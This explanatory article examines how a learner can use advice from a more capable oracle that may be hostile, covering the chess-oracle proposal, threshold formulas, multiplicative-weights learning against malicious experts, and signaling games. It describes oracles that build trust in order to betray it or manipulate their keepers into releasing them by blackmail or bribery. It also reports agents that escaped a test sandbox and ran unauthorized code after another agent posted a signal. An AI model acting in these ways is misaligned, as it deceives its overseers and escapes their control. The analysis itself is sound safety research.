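# Learning from advisers whose aims are unknown or hostile: theory, self-play training and evidence

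## What is the problem of an adviser whose aims are unknown?

People often take advice from someone who knows more than they do, such as a doctor or a mechanic. The adviser's greater knowledge makes the advice useful but also hard to check. If the adviser may also want the recipient to fail, the recipient has to decide what to do with suggestions it can neither verify nor trust. Economists have long studied versions of this problem in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. AI safety researchers took it up because they expect people to rely on machines far more capable than their users, perhaps before anyone has confirmed the machines' aims.

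*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) presents the problem as a game of chess. A player faces a human opponent. Before the game, a random draw assigns the player one oracle, a program that can only exchange messages with the player and that plays far better than either person. The oracle is either friendly, with the aim that the player wins, or hostile, with the aim that the player loses. The player knows the odds of the draw but not whether the oracle is friendly or hostile, which game theorists call its type. The odds are poor enough that a player who always obeyed the oracle would do worse than one who always ignored it. The problem is whether the player can still benefit from the advice.

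Suppose, for illustration, that a player wins half of all games without help and that no games are drawn. Miller and colleagues guess that someone who follows a perfect friendly oracle might win 99% of games against a world-class opponent, though they add that the true figure could well be 90% or 99.9%. We can round this up to a certain win, and assume that always obeying a hostile oracle is a certain loss. If the oracle is friendly with probability 0.3, a player who always obeys wins 30% of games, and one who always refuses wins 50%. A player who knew the oracle's type would obey only a friendly one and win 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%, so there are up to fifteen percentage points to gain over always refusing. A player who doesn't know the type might try to gain some of them by following only suggestions whose point is clear, or by questioning the oracle where the rules allow it, but a hostile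 oracle will prepare for such selective listening.

### Hostile advice and bad advice

Someone buying a used car might get help from a friend who knows little about cars or from a mechanic paid by the seller. The friend will make mistakes, but they will be more or less random, and the buyer will catch the silly ones. The mechanic will correctly point out the worn tyres but won't mention the faulty gearbox.

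In chess, a weak adviser will sometimes recommend a move that leaves the queen undefended. The player sees this and declines, so accepting only moves that look sound filters out a good share of a weak adviser's errors. This rule is much less effective against a hostile adviser, which searches for moves that look better than they are. Miller and colleagues expect such an adviser to steer the game toward positions where a natural-looking move leads to a loss several turns later. They also describe a task without an opponent, in which the player chooses inputs to a mathematical function and can only roughly estimate the output. In this task, a suggestion worth trying from a random source may not be worth trying from an adviser whose aims are unknown, because the suggestion is probably either much better or much worse than it looks.

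Whether a move looks natural depends on the player judging it, so a hostile oracle needs a model of its victim as well as skill at chess. Rough models of this kind exist. McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) customised a strong chess program to predict the moves people make, and had some success predicting their serious mistakes.

A hostile oracle may also give good advice now in order to be believed later, which makes an adviser's record a weaker test of its aims. The oracle's skill is not in doubt, so ten good moves in a row are evidence of friendliness only to the extent that a hostile oracle would have been unwilling to give them. Both good and bad advice carry risks for a hostile oracle. Strong moves may put the player in a position they can win without more help. After a bad move, the opponent may miss the winning reply, and the player may then notice it and stop listening to the oracle.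 The oracle therefore has to choose when to give bad advice, though in chess a single bad move may be enough to lose the game.

The player's doubt also makes it harder for the friendly oracle to help. Studies of solved endgames have shown that perfect play can look strange to people, so the friendly oracle's best move may be the one the player trusts least. If it switches to moves the player can understand, it gives up some of the strength that made it worth consulting. Announcing its good intentions would not remove the doubt, because a hostile oracle can say the same thing.

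### Terms from game theory and machine learning

Chess is a zero-sum game, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The learner (the agent that receives the advice and makes the decision, here the chess player) is also in a zero-sum game with the oracle if the oracle is hostile, but not if it is friendly, because their payoffs then rise together. The learner does not know which of these two games it is playing.

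A prior is the probability the learner gives to "friendly" before seeing any advice, 0.3 in the example above. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising it. For each type, the learner multiplies its prior probability by the probability that an oracle of that type would send the advice received, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the oracle recommends a solid, unremarkable move. If friendly oracles do this 90% of the time and hostile ones 60%, the probability of "friendly" rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39. If hostile oracles also do it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 0.3, however good the move was.

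A hostile oracle, though, picks its own percentages based on how it expects the learner to react. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Driving on the right is an everyday example, because no driver gains by switching to the left while everyone else stays on the right. In the chess case, suppose the learner accepts any suggestion that loses nothing within three moves. A hostile oracle will respond with traps that close on the fourth, and the learner will then want to look further ahead or accept fewer suggestions. They reach an equilibrium only when the learner's way of checking is a best reply to the oracle's way of deceiving, and vice versa.

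Reinforcement learning trains a program by having it try actions, receive a numerical reward, and shift toward the actions that earned more. In chess, the reward can come at the end of the game, with one point for a win, half for a draw and nothing for a loss. In self-play, the program practises against copies of itself or other programs in training, so its opponents improve as it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess through self-play from the rules alone. In a 100-game match announced in 2017, it beat Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Miller and colleagues propose training the learner and both kinds of oracle through self-play because nobody has a library of games in which a superhuman adviser secretly sabotaged a player, and self-play could in principle generate one.

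### Why consult a machine whose aims nobody has verified?

The chess case is a small model of the oracle approach, a proposal for handling very powerful AI. AI alignment is the attempt to give such a system goals that agree well enough with human ones. Developers usually release software and then fix what goes wrong, but Miller and colleagues argue that this would end in disaster if a system took control before its makers had got its goals right. The oracle approach would give the makers more time to do so. Until they had verified the system's aims, they would let it only answer questions, such as "How do we cure cancer?", over a narrow channel, and they would not fully trust the answers.

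The philosopher Nick Bostrom was an early defender of building an AI that only answers questions. In the mailing-list message *Re: Passive AI*, he argued that a wise user could ask it questions that make later steps safer, while an unwise user would presumably have built something more dangerous anyway. Others hoped that such a system would need no goals, and so could have no bad ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this in the essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, arguing that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the first detailed treatment of the control problem for such systems, concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

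One problem is that an adviser can act on the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box that lets out only the oracle's answers, and point out that a capable oracle could still use those answers to get its keepers to release it. The methods they list include feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery. They propose two designs meant to remove its motive for doing this.

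One proposal is the counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, an automatic process hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits until the true outcome is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if not, and S scores the answer o against the true quantity F so that an honest best estimate gets the highest score on average. Since the oracle is never rewarded for an answer that people read, it gains nothing by manipulating them. The drawback is that it predicts a world in which nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies in a simulation where publishing a forecast changes the profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earns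 7.8 once a forecast of 6 is public. The error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but stayed well above zero for published ones.

The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list that its makers consider safe. Its reward must also depend only on the current answer, since otherwise it might spread a dangerous message over a series of harmless answers.

Both designs assume that the oracle pursues the reward its makers wrote down, which is uncertain when its aims are unknown. Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers also doesn't prevent it from giving a wrong one. A chess oracle that may only name a legal move has very low bandwidth, since it chooses among a few dozen options, but it can still lose the game for a player who follows its advice. The designs address escape, while the chess case concerns whether the advice is useful to a person who has to act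 on it, which would be a problem even if escape were impossible. Miller and colleagues themselves rate the oracle approach as only moderately promising and think it would work for a short time at best.

### Advisers in current systems

In 2020 this set-up was hypothetical outside of games, but it is now a commercial product. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a feature in which a cheaper language model carries out a task and consults a stronger one when it gets stuck. The stronger model only sends guidance; it uses no tools and produces no output for the user. Anthropic reports that its small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and 41.2% with the larger Opus as adviser.

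All of this assumes a friendly adviser. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation suggests an instruction for the weaker model on coding tasks: "Give the advice serious weight." The weaker model may depart from the advice if a step fails in practice or a source contradicts it, but it should not treat passing its own test as evidence that the advice is wrong. If its findings conflict with the advice, it should ask the adviser which consideration decides the matter. This policy is sensible when one company supplies both models, but it would be close to the worst possible policy with a hostile adviser, because it discounts the learner's own checks and lets the adviser settle disagreements.

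Research on such pairs has so far focused mostly on getting more out of helpful advice. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) presents advisers trained to write guidance for each input to a second model, which stays unchanged. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that decides when a weaker model should consult a stronger one. On a set of software repair tasks, the weaker model succeeded 18% of the time alone and 48% with well-timed advice, while the stronger model alone succeeded 62% of the time. Ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the remaining failures, and human reviewers confirmed that relevant advice had reached the weaker model in such cases. Sowietzki and colleagues therefore stress that deciding when to ask for advice and deciding whether to follow it are separate problems. They treat ignored advice as a defect, which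 it is when the adviser is friendly. If some of the advisers had been hostile, ignoring advice might have saved some runs, but only by luck, since the model was not telling good advice from bad.

Agents that work on the open internet also receive suggestions, in code submissions or on message boards, from parties that nobody chose for them. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents with advisers whose helpful or malicious aim the agents cannot see. The paper cites an incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, but it ran unauthorized code after another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board. Taking that message as authority without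 asking who had sent it and why was enough to cause the failure, even if the second agent was not hostile to the first.

### What to do, how to train it, and what the training teaches

Discussions of the chess case tend to mix three questions. The first is what the learner's best policy is, given its prior and its own ability to judge moves. In simple games, this can be worked out by hand. The second is how to get a program or a person to follow that policy. A good policy may exist that no training method finds, for example because the learner gives up on advice early in training and never discovers how to test it. The third is what we could learn from success or failure in chess about a far stronger adviser in a far wider domain.

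Miller and colleagues want to measure how low the chance of a friendly oracle must fall before a trained learner ignores all advice. They would count a threshold of 40% as worse news about powerful oracles than one of 20%. In a workshop version of their paper, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) add that if players cannot reasonably use the oracles to improve their chess, the oracle approach becomes less likely to be useful. But a high threshold could result from poor training rather than from the advice being worth little at those odds, and in that case it would not be evidence about oracles in general.

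A low threshold would also call for caution. A learner might cope with a hostile chess oracle because chess positions are fully visible and a bad move often becomes obvious within a few turns, but advice on medicine or engineering lacks both advantages. Miller and colleagues accept that their training would be no use against an oracle able to manipulate people into acting against their own interests, and they worry that developers who had outsmarted a chess oracle might feel ready for a general one. They propose repeating the experiment across many games, varying the gap in skill, the length of messages and the odds that the oracle is friendly, and relying on a future oracle only in the kinds of situation where learners had coped.

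## When should a learner act on advice it cannot trust?

In the simplest version of the chess player's problem, the adviser makes one suggestion, the learner cannot judge it, and the learner must either follow it or act alone. Let g be the learner's average payoff from following a friendly adviser, b its payoff from following a hostile one, and d its payoff from acting alone, where b is less than d and d is less than g. A learner with prior p earns p × g + (1 − p) × b on average by following. This is more than d when

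p > (d − b) / (g − b).

The right-hand side is a threshold equal to what the learner risks by listening, as a share of the range between the worst and best results. In the earlier chess example, g is 1, b is 0 and d is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 and a player with a prior of 0.3 should refuse. Greater oracle skill has no clear net effect on the threshold. It raises g if the oracle is friendly, which lowers the threshold, but it lowers b if the oracle is hostile, which raises the threshold.

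### Many doors and one prize

Miller and colleagues give a case where even a very suspicious learner should obey. A prize is behind one of N doors. The oracle knows which one, but the learner does not and may open only one door. Obeying a friendly oracle always wins (g = 1), obeying a hostile one never does (b = 0), and guessing wins with probability 1/N (d = 1/N). The learner should therefore obey if its prior that the oracle is friendly is above 1/N. With ten doors and a prior of 0.3, obeying wins 30% of the time and guessing wins 10%. With a hundred doors, the learner should obey even an oracle that is 98% likely to be hostile, because obeying wins 2% of the time and guessing wins 1%.

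The threshold is so low because the learner knows nothing. A chess player also chooses among dozens of legal moves, but their own choice is far better than a random one, so d is high and they have more to lose by following bad advice. All else being equal, a more competent learner should require more trust before acting on advice.

If the prior probability that the oracle is honest is below 1/N, where N is the number of options, the learner should not follow the oracle's suggestion, but it might still learn something from it. Suppose there are three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the prior is 0.2. If a hostile oracle always names an empty door, the named door holds the prize with probability 0.2 and each of the others with probability 0.4. A learner that opens one of the others wins 40% of the time, compared with 33% if it guesses.

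A hostile oracle can prevent this by sometimes naming the right door. Assume that a friendly oracle always does so and a hostile one does so with probability q. The named door then holds the prize with probability p + (1 − p) × q. The hostile oracle sets this equal to 1/N, which gives q = (1/N − p) / (1 − p), or one sixth in the example. If it spreads its lies evenly over the empty doors, every door holds the prize with probability one third, and the suggestion carries no information about where the prize is. The learner can then do no better than open a door at random, and the hostile oracle loses nothing by telling such a learner the truth one time in six, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

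The trick fails when p, the prior probability that the oracle is friendly, is above 1/N. Because a friendly oracle suggests honestly, the named door is then a better choice than a guess, even if a hostile oracle does its worst and always names an empty door. The learner's chance of winning is therefore p or 1/N, whichever is larger.

### When there is little left to lose

The threshold also changes during a game. Suppose a chess player has blundered and now expects to win only 2% of the time. If a friendly oracle could still win 40% of such positions and a hostile one would lose them all, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%. The player should obey even an oracle that is 90% likely to be hostile, because it can take away only a 2% chance of winning. If the player would win 95% of the time alone, the threshold is at least 95%.

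Miller and colleagues see the near-hopeless case as a problem for their own experiment. A player in a lost position obeys blindly, so its behaviour doesn't show how to handle untrustworthy advice. A researcher might see a trained learner follow its oracle fairly often at a prior of 0.1 and wrongly conclude that it had learned to sort good advice from bad, when it had obeyed only in lost games. Two equally good learners could also appear to have different thresholds only because one played from worse positions.

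One suggested remedy is to track the learner's estimate of its winning chances and compare this with whether the advice changed its move. Another is to choose a game in which the outcome can always get much worse. In a modified version of Go, for example, the learner could try to maximise its final score instead of its chance of winning. Suppose it is heading for a 20-point defeat. Friendly advice would turn this into a 30-point win, and hostile advice into an 80-point defeat. The learner should then follow the advice only if the probability that it is friendly exceeds 60 / 110, or about 55%, even though it is almost certain to lose without it.

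### Advice the learner can check

So far the learner has had no way to judge the suggestion. Miller and colleagues consider what judgement adds in their task, where the learner chooses inputs to a function and the output is its payoff. If the learner can easily compute the output for any input, it can test each suggestion and discard those that don't improve on its own best input. A hostile adviser can then only waste a little of the learner's time. The threshold falls to zero, because following only verified suggestions earns g with a friendly adviser and still earns d with a hostile one.

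If the learner can compute the output for only some inputs, Miller and colleagues expect a friendly adviser to look for the best suggestion among those inputs. The learner misses any better suggestion outside this set, but it no longer has to trust the adviser. The original threshold still applies to inputs the learner cannot evaluate.

The hardest case is a check that makes mistakes. Suppose it approves a friendly adviser's suggestion with probability s and a hostile adviser's with probability f. By Bayes' rule, the learner should follow an approved suggestion when

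(p × s) / ((1 − p) × f) > (d − b) / (g − d).

The left side is the odds that an approved suggestion came from a friendly adviser. The right side is the loss from following hostile advice divided by the gain from following friendly advice, which is 1 with the chess numbers. If the prior is 0.3, s is 0.9 and f is 0.2, the left side is 0.27 / 0.14, or about 1.9. This is greater than 1, so the player should follow approved suggestions and play alone otherwise. The player then wins 56.5% of games, compared with 50% for refusing all advice and 65% for a player who knew the oracle's type.

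These gains disappear once f rises above about 0.39, and f depends on the adviser. A player who tested the check on ordinary bad moves might measure an f of 0.2, but f could be higher against a hostile oracle, which searches for bad moves that pass. Miller and colleagues give the example of a learner designing the cheapest bridge that survives a certain stress in a physics simulation. A hostile adviser would look for design changes that seem helpful but introduce a hidden flaw.

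A learner can therefore do better with weaker advice that it can check fully. Suppose that with a friendly oracle restricted to fully checkable suggestions, the player would win only 80% of games, and that the player detects every bad suggestion and plays alone after it. The player then wins 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59% of games, more than with the stronger advice and the faulty check.

### Repeated advice and the Hedge algorithm

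A learner that gets advice many times can judge it by its results instead of relying on a prior. The standard mathematical treatment is prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" is any source of recommendations, good or bad. Its best-known method is the Hedge algorithm, a form of multiplicative weights.

Hedge starts with equal weights on K options. In each round it picks an option with probability proportional to its weight. It then receives the loss, between 0 and 1, that each option would have brought in that round, and multiplies each option's weight by e^(−η × loss). The learning rate η sets how much a given loss reduces an option's weight. A learner with one adviser can either follow the advice or ignore it, so K is 2.

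Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single option that turned out best. If the learner knows the number of rounds T in advance and sets η accordingly, Hedge keeps expected regret at or below √(T ln K / 2) for any sequence of losses.

The proof follows the sum of the weights. If each weight starts at 1, the sum starts at K. After T rounds, it is at least as large as the weight of the best option, which is e^(−η × L), where L is that option's total loss. Each round also multiplies the sum by at most e^(−η × ℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the learner's expected loss in that round. Together these facts limit the regret to

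ln K / η + η × T / 8.

The first term is large when the learner reacts too slowly to each result, and the second is large when it reacts too strongly. Setting η = √(8 ln K / T) makes the two terms equal and gives the bound above.

For 1,000 rounds and two options, the bound is √(1,000 × 0.693 / 2), or about 19. Suppose the learner would lose 500 rounds by always ignoring the adviser. If the adviser is hostile and always following it would lose all 1,000, Hedge loses at most about 519 on average. If the adviser is friendly and always following it would lose none, Hedge loses at most about 19 on average. In both cases, the learner comes close to the better policy without estimating how likely the adviser is to be friendly.

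This is a strong result, but it depends on full feedback, where the learner finds out how the options it did not choose would have turned out. A weather forecaster gets this feedback, but a chess player who declines a move never sees how the game would have gone with it. When the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, it must use some rounds to try each option, and the best possible bounds are larger, growing roughly with √(T × K).

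Comparing the learner with a single fixed option also hides some losses. Suppose an adviser is always right for 500 rounds and always wrong for the next 500. A learner that is right half the time on its own loses 500 rounds whether it always follows the adviser or always ignores it. Hedge is guaranteed to lose no more than about 519, but a learner that stopped following the adviser after round 500 would lose only 250. The comparison also does not account for what a hostile adviser would have suggested if the learner had behaved differently.

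### A hostile adviser that knows the learning rule

Setting the learning rate correctly matters more when one of the experts is hostile. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a forecaster that predicts a series of yes-or-no outcomes by taking a weighted average of two experts' predictions. The honest expert, which we can think of as the learner's own judgement, is right with probability μ in each round. The malicious expert knows the true outcome, the honest expert's accuracy and the forecaster's rule, and tries to maximise the forecaster's total loss. After each round, the forecaster multiplies the weight of any expert that was wrong by a constant ε.

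Etesami and colleagues show that a malicious expert that must fix its whole plan in advance can do little better than lie every time. Over a long run, the forecaster then loses an average of 1 − μ per round, the same as if it had listened only to the honest expert. A malicious expert that knows nothing about the outcomes can do no more harm than it would by tossing a coin.

A malicious expert that adapts over time does more damage, and in simulations by Etesami and colleagues its advantage grew with the number of rounds. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves that such an expert can push the long-run average loss above 1 − μ, but never beyond 1 − μ². The proof uses a simple strategy in which the malicious expert lies whenever its weight is at the starting level. If the honest expert was right in that round,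 the lie lowers the malicious expert's weight, and it then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which returns the malicious expert's weight to the starting level.

In one example, an honest expert is right 80% of the time, both experts start with equal weight, and ε = 1/e, the value used in the simulations. The malicious expert's weight moves between 0.50 and 0.27. In the long run, the malicious expert lies in only a fifth of the rounds, yet the forecaster's average loss rises from 0.20 to about 0.24. An expert that lied in every round would soon lose nearly all its influence.

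The weakness lies in the constant ε, which corresponds to a fixed learning rate. With a fixed η, the term η × T / 8 in the bound on Hedge's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Bayraktar and colleagues instead used a rate of √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t, which shrinks over time, and proved that the long-run average loss then returns to 1 − μ even against an adaptive liar. This version can be run without knowing T in advance, and its regret over 1,000 rounds is at most about 38, twice the earlier figure.

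### When one mistake is final

A regret of 19 is acceptable if each lost round costs a little money, but not if a lost round can kill the patient. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume the learner can recover from every mistake, and essentially rely on trying everything. Hedge does the same, since it begins by following the adviser half the time.

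Plaut and colleagues replace the sum of losses with a product. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the chance of getting through all of them. If the small risks it takes while learning add up to 19, its chance of survival is about e^(−19), or six in a billion. This chance keeps falling as the total grows, even if the risk per round shrinks as the learner improves. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore sets a stricter goal, in which total regret must approach zero as the number of rounds increases.

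Both papers address this problem by giving the learner a mentor it may consult a limited number of times. Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner could learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, their algorithm brings both its regret and its rate of asking toward zero as the number of rounds increases. The basic idea is to act alone in situations close to ones the learner has already asked about, and to ask in unfamiliar ones.

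The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor, which is little use if the mentor is hostile. A learner with a single adviser of unknown type would have to ask for help from the adviser it doubts. Under the one-shot rule, if a good result has a value of 1, acting alone 0.5 and following hostile advice −100, the learner should follow the advice only if it is more than 99.5% sure that the adviser is friendly.

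### Reinforcement learners with unreliable teachers

Researchers have long let reinforcement learners ask one another for advice to speed up learning, usually assuming that the advisers mean well. *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (2020) identified this assumption as a limitation and introduced malicious agents that give false advice. Its defence uses differential privacy, a data protection technique that adds random noise to an answer so that changing one record in a dataset barely changes the result. Adding such noise to advice can limit how much any single message influences the learner, whoever sent it.

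In *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same group (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used the technique again, this time to let agents use advice from a slightly different situation, with noise added to allow for the difference. They simulated two to six robots searching a grid for targets and averaged the results over 500 runs. On the larger grids, the robots needed up to 20% fewer steps than robots without advice, and up to 10% fewer than robots using an earlier advice method. None of the advisers was malicious. An agent could give advice only if it had visited the situation at least as often as the agent asking. This rule screens out inexperienced advisers, but a hostile oracle would have enough experience to pass it.

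Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, tested harmful advice. A student program had to find a goal on a ten-by-ten grid, and the goal moved among five places every ten episodes. Each of five teachers had already learned the way to one of these places, and the student consulted the teacher whose place was closest to the current goal. The teacher's availability was the probability that it gave any advice, and its accuracy was the probability that it then recommended the action it rated best rather than the one it rated worst. Mesto and Cruz tried five levels of availability and five of accuracy, with 50 runs for each combination.

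| Teachers | Average reward | Episodes in which the student reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| Availability 0.2, accuracy 0.2 | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| Availability 0.6, accuracy 0.6 | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| Availability 1.0, accuracy 1.0 | 9.23 | 85.0% |

Mesto and Cruz report a sharp threshold at 0.6 for both availability and accuracy, below which the student did about as badly as it did without advice. They tested only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so the real threshold could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. They suggest that more frequent bad advice disrupts the student's learning. A simpler cause may also contribute, which is that good and bad advice can cancel out. If good advice takes the student one step closer to the goal and bad advice takes it one step further away, a student that always obeys makes no progress on average at an accuracy of 0.5.

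The student in this study followed every piece of advice it received, so the experiment measures how much bad advice an obedient learner can tolerate. It provides little evidence about whether a learner can come to ignore bad advice. The teachers also made their errors at random, so the student did not face an oracle that saves its worst advice for when it matters most.

A second experiment, in which the student chose among its teachers, shows how a learner can come to trust an adviser for a poor reason. All five teachers had learned to reach the same goal, but under different reward schemes. The student consulted whichever teacher had the highest total reward so far. It chose the most "conservative" teacher, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.05 per step, 93.16% of the time, and the teacher with a reward of 100 and a penalty of 0.1 only 1.49% of the time.

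Mesto and Cruz see this as a natural preference for cautious advice that could make robots safer. They trace it to the student's early failures. Teachers with small step penalties lose less while the student is still wandering, so their totals move ahead and the student keeps consulting them. This explanation is incomplete, because the student rarely chose another teacher with a smaller penalty (0.01 per step) and a larger reward (10). The totals also depend on the size of the rewards, not just the quality of the advice. The lesson for a suspicious learner, more modest than a preference for caution, is that always returning to the adviser with the best record can make an early lead permanent. Hedge avoids this because it scores every option in every round, including the ones it did not choose.

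### Telling a friend from a foe by its behaviour

A hostile adviser, unlike an incompetent one, responds to the learner. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learners, includes a task based on this difference. The agent enters one of three rooms, in which a friend, a foe or chance has placed the rewards. The foe anticipates predictable choices, so the agent has to randomise in that room. The task tests whether an agent can detect and adapt to these intentions.

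*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) defines an environment as friendly or hostile by how it reacts to the agent's private strategy, which it may know from past experience or from spying. The paper's main example is a slot machine with two levers, one of which pays out in each round. By default, the machine places the reward behind the first lever 40% of the time and behind the second 60%. It then multiplies the chance of each placement by e^(β × U), where U is the payoff that the agent's strategy would earn from that placement, and rescales the chances so that they add up to 100%. The machine is friendly if β is positive and hostile if β is negative, and it has more power to react the further β is from zero.

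Ortega and Legg compared an agent that picked levers by coin toss with one that pulled each lever 500 times in a fixed order. Both pull each lever about half the time, so a machine that ignores the agent's strategy should pay them the same. Their formula gives the following average rewards per round:

| Machine | β | Coin toss | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
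| Hostile | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very hostile | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The coin-tossing agent is safe against every machine, but it earns the same from each, so it cannot tell from its earnings which one it faces. The predictable agent can tell them apart, but it loses heavily if the machine is hostile. Similarly, a learner has to give an adviser some influence to find out how the adviser would use it.

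Knowing the machine's attitude matters because that attitude changes the best action as well as the expected reward. In a second experiment, Ortega and Legg used four levers whose average payoffs rose from −0.2 to 0.2 while the spread of the payoffs fell. Against an indifferent machine, the agent did best with the lever that had the highest average. Against a hostile one, it had to mix its choices. With a sufficiently friendly machine, it did best with a lever that had a lower average but a wider spread. The machine could shift those payoffs upward more easily, so an agent that treated a friendly machine as indifferent would also lose reward.

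They also simulated an environment that chose the labels for a program sorting points into two classes. When the environment was slightly hostile (β = −0.1), it shifted the labels of one class toward the program's dividing line. At β = −1, it flipped the labels, which caused nearly the largest possible error. The program did much better when it could respond by slightly randomising where it drew the line.

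For detection, Ortega and Legg suggest starting with a prior over β and updating it after each round. Another method is to test whether the environment's choices depend on the agent's strategy even after controlling for the agent's visible action. If they do, the environment must have information about the agent's private plans. The agent must then look at its payoffs to learn whether the environment's reaction helps or hurts it. Learning from past rounds also requires an assumption, such as that the environment's attitude and way of reacting stay the same over time. An adviser that builds trust in order to betray it would violate that assumption.

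## Can a friendly adviser show that it is friendly?

A friendly adviser has good reason to prove its aims, because its advice is wasted if the learner ignores it. Miller and colleagues object that a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can. The friendly oracle's chances of proving its aims therefore depend on what it can do besides talk.

Game theorists classify the possible outcomes by whether friendly and hostile advisers behave differently. In a separating equilibrium they do, so the learner can work out which type it has. In a pooling equilibrium they behave alike, and the learner learns nothing about the adviser's type. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) also describes cases in between, where the two types sometimes send the same message and the learner's estimate shifts without reaching certainty.

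A friendly oracle wants the learner to be able to tell the two types apart (separation), while a hostile one wants them to look the same (pooling). Miller and colleagues add that a hostile oracle would prefer a "false separating equilibrium", in which the learner wrongly concludes that the oracle is friendly. This is not strictly an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium the learner's beliefs match how each type actually behaves. It can happen only if the learner misjudges what a hostile oracle is willing to do.

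### Two doors and two prizes

Miller and colleagues illustrate separation with a game in which the learner must open two of many doors, one after the other, and keeps whatever it finds. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The oracle knows what is behind every door and names one before each choice. Miller and colleagues give no numbers, so suppose there are ten doors, the prizes are worth 10 and 2, and the oracle is friendly with probability 0.3.

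A friendly oracle first names the door with the great prize, and the learner opens it. Because the learner finds the great prize, it follows the second suggestion too and collects the small prize, for a total of 12. If the first door hides anything else, the learner concludes that the oracle is hostile and picks a second door at random.

To pass as friendly, a hostile oracle would have to give the learner the great prize, worth 10. The learner would then trust it in the second round, but the oracle could use that trust only to keep the learner from a prize worth 2. If it names an empty door first, the learner guesses among nine doors that hold prizes worth 12 in total, and wins 12/9, or about 1.3, on average. The hostile oracle prefers this to giving away 10, so it does not copy the friendly one.

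The learner also benefits from opening the first door named, which earns it 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 1.33, or about 4.5 on average, compared with 2.4 for two random guesses. If the prior probability that the oracle is friendly is below about 10%, the learner does better to avoid the named door, and the equilibrium no longer holds. Even when the equilibrium holds, the learner must waste its first guess to find out that an oracle is hostile.

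### Adding a trap

In a second version, one of the otherwise empty doors hides a trap. The trap does nothing if the learner opens that door first, but the learner loses, say, 100 if it opens that door second. Miller and colleagues argue that no separating equilibrium exists in this version.

Suppose the friendly oracle still begins with the great prize and the learner still trusts any oracle that does so. A hostile oracle can now give the learner 10 and then send it into the trap, for a total of −90. If the hostile oracle names an empty door first, the learner guesses among the other nine doors, whose values sum to 10 + 2 − 100 = −88, and gets about −9.8 on average. The hostile oracle therefore does more harm by copying the friendly one.

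But if hostile oracles always copy, the probability of "friendly" stays at 0.3 after the learner finds the great prize. Following the second suggestion would then earn 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 100 = −69.4, while a random guess earns about −10.9. A learner that ignores advice it distrusts will guess, and ends up with −0.9 in total. The hostile oracle has given the learner the great prize without winning its trust, and would have done better by naming an empty door. Once hostile oracles stop copying, however, finding the great prize again proves that an oracle is friendly, so the learner trusts it and a hostile oracle does better by copying.

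If the friendly oracle always begins with the great prize, there is an equilibrium only if the hostile oracle and the learner both randomise. The hostile oracle copies the friendly one about 6% of the time, which leaves the learner indifferent between following the second suggestion and guessing. The learner follows the second suggestion about 10% of the time, which leaves the hostile oracle indifferent between copying and naming an empty door. Even with a friendly oracle, the learner then gets only about 0.4 on average, because it usually guesses in the second round and risks the trap.

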